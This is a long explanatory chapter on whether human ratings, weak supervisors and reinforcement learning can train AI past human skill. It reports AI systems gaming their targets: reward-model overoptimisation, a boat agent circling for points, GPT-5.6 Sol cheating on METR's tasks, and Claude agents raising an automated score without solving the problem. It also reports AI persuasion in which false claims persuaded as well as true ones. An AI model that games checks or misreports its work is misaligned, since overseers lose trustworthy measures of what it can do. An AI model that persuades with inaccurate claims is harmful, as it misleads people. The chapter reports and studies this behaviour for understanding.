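Developers who want a model to write well often ask people to judge its answers, then train it to give answers they rate highly. They rely on human judgment because they can't check the quality of a summary against measurements, the way AlphaFold's designers could check its predicted structures. If the raters' skill limits the model, the limit should be what they can recognise as good, which may be well above what they can write.

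### Learning to summarise from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used posts from Reddit, a discussion website where people often add a short summary to a long post. They first trained a model to imitate these summaries. The penalty in imitation training doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless change of word, and the model learns to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones.

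The researchers then paid people to read a post with two summaries and pick the better one. They used almost 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any summary a score. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer the first summary:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−difference))

If the summaries score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. The training penalty is calculated as it was for the chess models. It is 0.31 if the person preferred the first summary and 1.31 if they preferred the second.

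In the last step, the summarising model practised by reinforcement learning. It wrote a summary and received this reward:

reward model's score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the one the imitation model gives to the same summary. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the imitation model to write the summary, the reward falls by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. Diplodocus had a similar penalty to keep it close to human play. Here the penalty also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores for very strange text are unreliable.

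People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human ratings, to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on ratings, it was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. Raters gave this model's summaries the top overall mark 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries.

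So the raters thought the model wrote better summaries than the people it had first imitated. Those people were ordinary users of a website, not professional editors, so their summaries weren't very hard to beat. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of carefully written summaries for a model to imitate, so some of the advantage may have come from the amount of effort spent on the ratings.

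### How judgement can improve on writing

Suppose a model's summaries are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a rater could write one that scores 60. If, instead of writing one, the rater picks the best of ten summaries by the model, the chosen summary will score about 91 on average. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write summaries like the chosen ones on its first attempt.

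Real raters make mistakes, but a reward model that learns from many of them can average out some of these mistakes, as Goldberg's formulas did for individual psychologists. The researchers agreed with each other about which summary was better only 73% of the time. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, the larger reward model agreed with the paid raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

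Averaging ratings doesn't remove preferences that raters share. In an earlier project, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the model learned to copy heavily. The researchers thought less of these summaries than the raters did, so for the Reddit project they trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their judgements.

The reward model also had its own bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The summarising model learned to write longer summaries. This supports the target claim, but the effect was small enough that the model's summaries still beat the posters' after correcting for length.

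### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

Silver and Sutton say that training on what they call human prejudgement, where a person rates an action before seeing its consequences, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling". A system can't discover a better strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate, because training will push the system away from it.

Suppose an expert rates three treatment plans whose true values to a patient are 5, 7 and 9. The expert could have thought of only the first. The expert sees that the second is better, but finds the third bizarre and rates it 4. A system trained on these ratings will learn to suggest the second plan, which is better than the expert's own, and to avoid the third, which is the best. A system trained on patient outcomes could have found the third.

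Silver and Sutton object to human ratings that prejudge consequences, not to human opinions in themselves. In their example, an expert who judges a cake by its recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Their objection is therefore weaker for summaries than for medicine, because a summary is meant to be read and the rater has just read it. The objection is stronger where a good idea looks bad at first. A Go professional asked to rate AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner moves before seeing the rest of the game might well have rated some of them poorly.

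The argument holds if the system learns exactly what the raters reward, including their mistakes, but "impenetrable" seems too strong. Two lines of experiments suggest that real systems can fall short of the raters' judgement or go somewhat beyond it.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

In one test, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, each more heavily than the last, to write summaries that an early reward model would score highly, and asked people to rate the results. The ratings rose at first, then fell with more training, although the reward model predicted that they would keep rising. By the end, summaries with higher scores from the reward model tended to get lower ratings from people.

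This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Studying the effect closely takes many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and used the smaller models as the training target.

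The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. With larger *n*, the chosen answers differ more from the language model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues measured the difference by *d*, the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and found that the true quality of the chosen answer follows a simple formula:

true quality = *d* × (α − β*d*)

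α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. The highest point comes when *d* is α/2β. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, with the average answer counting as zero.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
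| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-scoring answer out of ten is probably good, but the best out of 60,000 is more likely to be an oddity that the small reward model badly overrates. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it held for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

Ordinary random errors wouldn't be enough to cause the fall. If half the variation in scores were random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, an answer that scored 4 points above average would really be 2 points above average. Choosing answers with higher scores would improve quality by less than the scores indicated, but it would never reduce quality. The reward models must have had errors of another kind, perhaps large ones on unusual answers.

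Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better answers and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than guessing. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in the summarisation work, had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

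The experiment shows that training can fail well before it reaches the limit of the raters' judgement, because the target is an imperfect copy of that judgement. Collecting more ratings lets training go further before it fails. The experiment gives little evidence about whether raters overlook good ideas, since the gold model was right by definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the reward model as given, without examining how far training can go with a particular set of preference data. It adds that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

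### Strong models with weak teachers

People who rate a system that knows more than they do will sometimes be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what a system learns from such a teacher by using a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To see how well the large model could do with a perfect teacher, they separately trained it on correct answers.

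Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student with correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student trained on the teacher's answers gets 72%, and the student trained on correct answers gets 80%. The first student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that exactly copied its teacher would recover none of the gap.

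Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training target to favour the student's own confident answers, even where these contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and over 40% with teachers closer to their own level. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the task a reward model has to do.

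Burns and colleagues think a large student model can beat its only teacher because it has already learned to do most of the task from its earlier training on text, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. Another model's mistakes also seem hard for it to copy, and larger students repeated their teacher's errors less often. But students did pick up some errors, and with a much weaker teacher, their accuracy often rose and then fell during training. With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, a student would learn to copy its teacher exactly.

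This is evidence against the strict ceiling claim, because a system trained on flawed judgements can become more accurate than the judge. It's much weaker evidence that people could train a superhuman system this way. GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, but nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance. Burns and colleagues make this point, and add that future models may be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

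Later work is mostly consistent with this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training target, and advises against training the student for too long. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that the usual approach of training on a weak model's labels "caps the student near the supervisor". *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that the success of reinforcement learning with scarce examples or unreliable rewards depends mostly on what the model learned beforehand.

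*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on predicting which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The copies proposed ideas and ran experiments for five days, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

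Some of the successful methods used checks that need no teacher. One had the student compare two replies in both orders and rewarded it for confidently choosing the same reply each time. This fits the view that the student already had most of the knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

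Another reason for caution is that the Claude agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers. People supervising a system that knew more than they did wouldn't have those answers. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries.

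### AI systems that out-persuade experts

Persuasion is an unusual skill because success consists entirely of how people react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with very persuasive people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text chat with a person or an AI system, without telling them which. These chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the proposal again. Others chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, which showed how much ratings would change without a political discussion.

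The researchers instructed six AI models from four companies to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
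|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. After allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that any individual persuader was better than the AI. By Cunningham's measure, the AI meets the strong standard against this group.

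In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This is another example of Griffiths's point about human time. Still, a tie with some of the world's best debaters puts the AI far above average human skill.

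The effects faded over the next five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to almost nothing for people. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so face-to-face persuasion or advice from a friend might have different effects.

The study didn't examine how the models had acquired this ability, so it can't show that human ratings produced it. But it reveals a weakness in such ratings. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Ratings collected as soon as a conversation ended would probably do little to favour the truth. Silver and Sutton's worry about judging too early applies here, even though the models were more persuasive than the human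 experts.

### The boat that went round in circles

A points score avoids the raters' mistakes, but someone still has to decide what earns points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

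The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and a two-minute race passes 40 of them. A boat that hits three targets every eight seconds will hit 45 in the same time, so circling earns 4,500 points and racing earns 4,000. (These numbers are invented.)

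Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, where designers give rewards along the way because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. These extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One remedy is to reward progress and subtract the same amount when it is undone, so that going in a full circle earns nothing overall. Li and colleagues used a reward of this kind, based on how much closer their robot arm moved to the goal.

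OpenAI also suggested having the agent imitate people, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. Very little human feedback might have been enough too, since even a viewer who could never have won could see that the boat wasn't racing. Human judgement would have been a better target than the score in this case, so Silver and Sutton's measured rewards don't remove the need for it. They partly accept this, since they propose adjusting the reward when users are unhappy.

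### Three results from one test

Gaming is harder to notice when the task is long and nobody watches the whole attempt. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs.

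METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
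| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in five attempts, cheating in two and failing in three. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the cheating attempts are left out. For several of METR's most informative long tasks, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data. The resulting estimate is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

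METR normally uses the first method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to review METR's post before publication.)

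GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence than the boat for the claim about training targets. METR's tasks were a test, not the model's training target, and METR says that a task's wording can also affect how often a model cheats. We know exactly what score the boat agent was trained to maximize. Anyone who had mapped the targets in the game and timed how long they took to reappear could have predicted the circling, and no amount of further training on that score would have taught the agent to finish the race. A training target can closely control a system's behaviour without producing what its designer wanted.

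## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

The boat's score was easy to compute but rewarded the wrong thing. For some problems, an easy check comes much closer to measuring what people want. A computer can compare a model's answer to a maths question with the known answer, or run a program the model wrote against a set of tests. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward.

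Nobody has to rate the model's reasoning or show it how to reason, so human judgement limits this method much less than it limits training on human ratings. But a language model starts with what it learned from human text, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

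*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), by a Chinese AI company, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started as a base model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train a base model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The company skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It only instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then give its answer.

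The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. It didn't check whether the reasoning made sense. The training method then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

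Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one. (The method also limits how far the model can move in one step, and includes a small penalty for drifting from a recent version of itself.)

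DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for these questions, because it had found that a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors during long training. Gao and colleagues measured the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions, which is close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average contestant's, which is Cunningham's weak standard, though the contestants are a selected group. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the scores now matter mainly because of how the model reached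 them.

As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, checked its own work more often and tried other approaches when one failed. The company hadn't trained it on examples of these behaviors. In the middle of one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps.

The model's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This fits the target claim because the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which made the answers slightly less accurate.

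### What the base model already knew

Guo and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model trained to imitate human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the examples people give it, since the chess model outplayed its teachers. In their own experiments, DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from several thousand examples of readable reasoning, scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On a Chinese mathematics contest it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models' training differed in several other ways, so these scores don't show whether the examples helped or hurt.

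DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had much more human help than AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* says in an appendix that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the appendix, this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

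The base model's 15.6% on the AIME is an average over many attempts. The model could have always solved about a sixth of the problems and never solved the others, or it could have solved every problem about a sixth of the time. In the second case, training might only need to make the model consistently solve problems it already solved occasionally.

### Counting problems solved at least once

Researchers tell these cases apart using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

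A hypothetical base model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 8 | 8% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model can solve some problems that the trained model can't, and it solves more problems overall once both models get 69 attempts at each.

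*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions of them trained on verifiable rewards, using maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

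In one of their examples, the score with one attempt rose during training while the score with 256 attempts fell. They also found that the base models could have produced the trained models' solutions, judging by the probabilities the base models assigned to those solutions. Six reinforcement learning methods had similar results.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but less likely to produce some that were already rare. Other researchers call this sharpening. Yue and colleagues contrast it with reinforcement learning in games such as Go, where programs discover new strategies. They also find that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

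Sharpening resembles what a low temperature did for the chess models, but it can achieve more. A low temperature makes a popular mistake more common, while training with an answer key makes the right answer more common even if it started out less likely than the mistake. So even if Yue and colleagues are correct, sharpening could let a model outperform the people it learned from by making it reliably solve problems that most of them get wrong.

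### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One reply is that a high pass@k may reflect luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would answer about 23% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts, and about 64% in 1,024. A base model that can rule out most of the thousand numbers would do much better, even if it couldn't solve the problems.

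*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A problem counts as solved only if at least one of the *K* attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

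Rewarding only correct answers can also improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are well reasoned. Of these, 90% reach the right answer, while only 20% of the badly reasoned ones do. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is 0.49. Well-reasoned solutions have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49, or about 1, and badly reasoned ones about −0.43. So training favours good reasoning even though the program never checks it, as long as good reasoning leads to the right answer more often. But this explains only how good reasoning becomes more common. If none of the model's solutions are well reasoned, training has no good reasoning to favour.

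Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about luck and checked some reasoning by hand, including on school-level word problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained correct reasoning. For the harder AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Luck was therefore not the main explanation for those successes, though the samples were small.

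Wen and colleagues examined far more solutions, but they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They checked some of its verdicts by hand, but the judge had learned from a reasoning model, so it might have been biased toward solutions that looked like the trained model's. Programming problems provide better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up in programming too, while Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model stayed ahead on recent programming problems.

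### When every attempt fails

The advantage formula shows why this training might fail to add new abilities. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is their average. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem, however many answers it generated.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will include at least one right answer about 8% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will need an average of about 1,250 groups to get one right answer. The hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from, therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

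Problems that have become too easy don't help either, because when every answer in a group is right, the advantages are also 0. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, saw this while training a small model on 12,000 maths problems. Within 50 steps, the model was getting every answer right on more than half of the problems. That share later levelled off at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 problems the model could still learn from.

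Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make the hardest problems solvable for a model. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They chose 20 problems, half solved only after many attempts and half never solved, and had the model study a teacher's solutions to them. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did all this three times, re-sorting the problems each time.

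They tested the method on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary training varied widely between models. By the scores they report, it raised one Qwen model's pass@256 by about 14 points and lowered that of Llama, Meta's open model, by about 15. The claim that such training narrows what a model can solve may therefore hold for only some models.

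The gain from the new method isn't strong evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. The teacher's solutions may have supplied whatever was new, and reinforcement learning may have made it reliable. Cai and colleagues say the two steps are meant to do this.

The base models' scores also look surprisingly low. One of the five had already learned to reason, and Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge other models' reasoning. Yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. The test conditions may have held it back, for example by cutting off long solutions. If so, some of the improvement could have come from learning to finish before the cutoff. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

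Another possibility is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a 2025 paper, trained a model for longer and concluded that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. It suggested that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and ended before the models had explored much. This is plausible, since a problem that the model solves in only one of every 1,250 groups of attempts needs a lot of training before it has any effect. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But more training can also make the model's answers less varied, so rare successes may disappear before the model learns from them.

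### Combining skills the model already has

A solution can be new even if every step in it is familiar. Someone who can add and multiply single digits may still have to learn long multiplication. Several researchers have therefore asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on whether the base model has the component skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes those solutions more common. If it has the skills but almost never combines them correctly, the problem is composition. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs to learn them another way first.

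Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 47215 becomes 72154. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 72154 becomes 02154. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first trained small models on different examples, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded a solution only if every step was right.

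The table shows pass@64 for two of the three models Qu used, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What the model had learned first | Qwen3-1.7B before | Qwen3-1.7B after | Gemma-3-1B before | Gemma-3-1B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3% | 38% | 2% | 24% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18% | 48% | 63% | 99% |
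| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The models in the third row could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems before reinforcement learning. The Qwen model never improved, because it had no successes to learn from. Gemma, Google's open model, improved a great deal. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes seem to have been enough to get the training started.

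In several of these cases, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as the score with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the trained model could solve many problems that the base model couldn't. Before training, nobody could in practice have used Gemma to solve these problems. It had solved a few problems of this kind, though, so a defender of the sharpening view could argue that the ability wasn't wholly new. Whether one success in tens of thousands of attempts counts as an ability is partly a matter of definition.

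The results support Qu's point about complete solutions better than the point about component skills. Models that had seen G only inside mixed sequences failed at doing G alone, even though they used it correctly in some full solutions. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills predicts anything that counting complete solutions doesn't. Qu also cites an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which models learned two functions separately and then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other.

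### Practising the parts or the whole

If a model needs complete solutions to learn from, developers might hope to train it on the easier parts and let it combine them later. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as editing a list. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number, while another practised sequences of them. For example, given the list 1, 2, 3, a model might have to insert 4 before the 3, delete the first number and then insert 5 in second place, which leaves 2, 5, 4, 3.

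Models that practised single operations got better at those but improved little on sequences, while models that practised sequences improved on both. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. All the models were nearly perfect at the single steps of this task, but as the task got longer, the accuracy of those that had practised only single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task.

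This is partly because errors build up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 10 steps correctly about 60% of the time, and 20 steps about 36% of the time. He et al. add that a sequence of operations takes the model into situations that single operations never produce.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that imitating worked solutions gives a model the skills it needs but leaves them tied to the problems where it saw them. A model might learn to substitute one equation into another only as part of a fixed routine. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work, can teach it which steps are useful elsewhere. In their experiments, models did best on unfamiliar combinations of skills when the worked solutions had covered every skill and reinforcement learning concentrated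 on new combinations. If reinforcement learning had left out a skill, practising combinations that used it repaired the gap, but practising the skill alone did not.

Their theory has the same condition as the advantage formula, because the model must sometimes take the useful step before training can reward it.

Xu and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary maths problems by joining them. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 7. They call this answer X, define Y as X − 6, and replace a 1 in the second problem with Y, so the model can't solve the second problem without solving the first. Joining problems turns ones that have become too easy into harder ones, and a computer can still check the final answer.

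A model with 4 billion parameters scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME after training on joined problems, compared with 23.3% after training on the originals. Starting with single problems and working up to chains of three raised its score to 37.9%. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 46.4% instead of 25.2%. These are averages for one attempt, so they show that the training improved the models' test performance, but not whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

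Xu and colleagues also found that a model trained on ordinary maths problems improved by 6.6 percentage points on joined ones. An ordinary maths problem already has several steps, so a model that practises on such problems also practises combining skills. This may explain why the training helped here, while practising the parts hardly helped in the list experiments.

### What small models can show

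DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about 20 times the size of the largest models in these comparisons, and Qu's models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say that most researchers use models with fewer than 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive.

A larger base model could gain more or less from reinforcement learning than a small one. It has more skills and solves hard problems more often, so training has more successes to build on. But it may also solve so many problems within 256 attempts that training can add little by this measure. Results for small models don't show which effect is stronger.

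The leading AI labs generally don't release their base models or publish enough detail about their training for outsiders to repeat these comparisons. A lab could test its own model by saving a version from before reinforcement learning and one from after, then giving both hundreds of attempts at each of the same new programming problems.

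## Mathematical problems that no person had solved

Somebody already knew the answers to the problems in all those comparisons. A model can do better on such problems than any single person, but a right answer can't take it beyond what people collectively know.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. People had already solved every problem in the set, though probably no mathematician working alone could match the model's score, since few people know so many fields well.

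An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so a correct solution adds to what people know. But it can be hard to tell whether a problem is still open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. (Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand questions.) But the model had found published solutions missing from the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists these problems.

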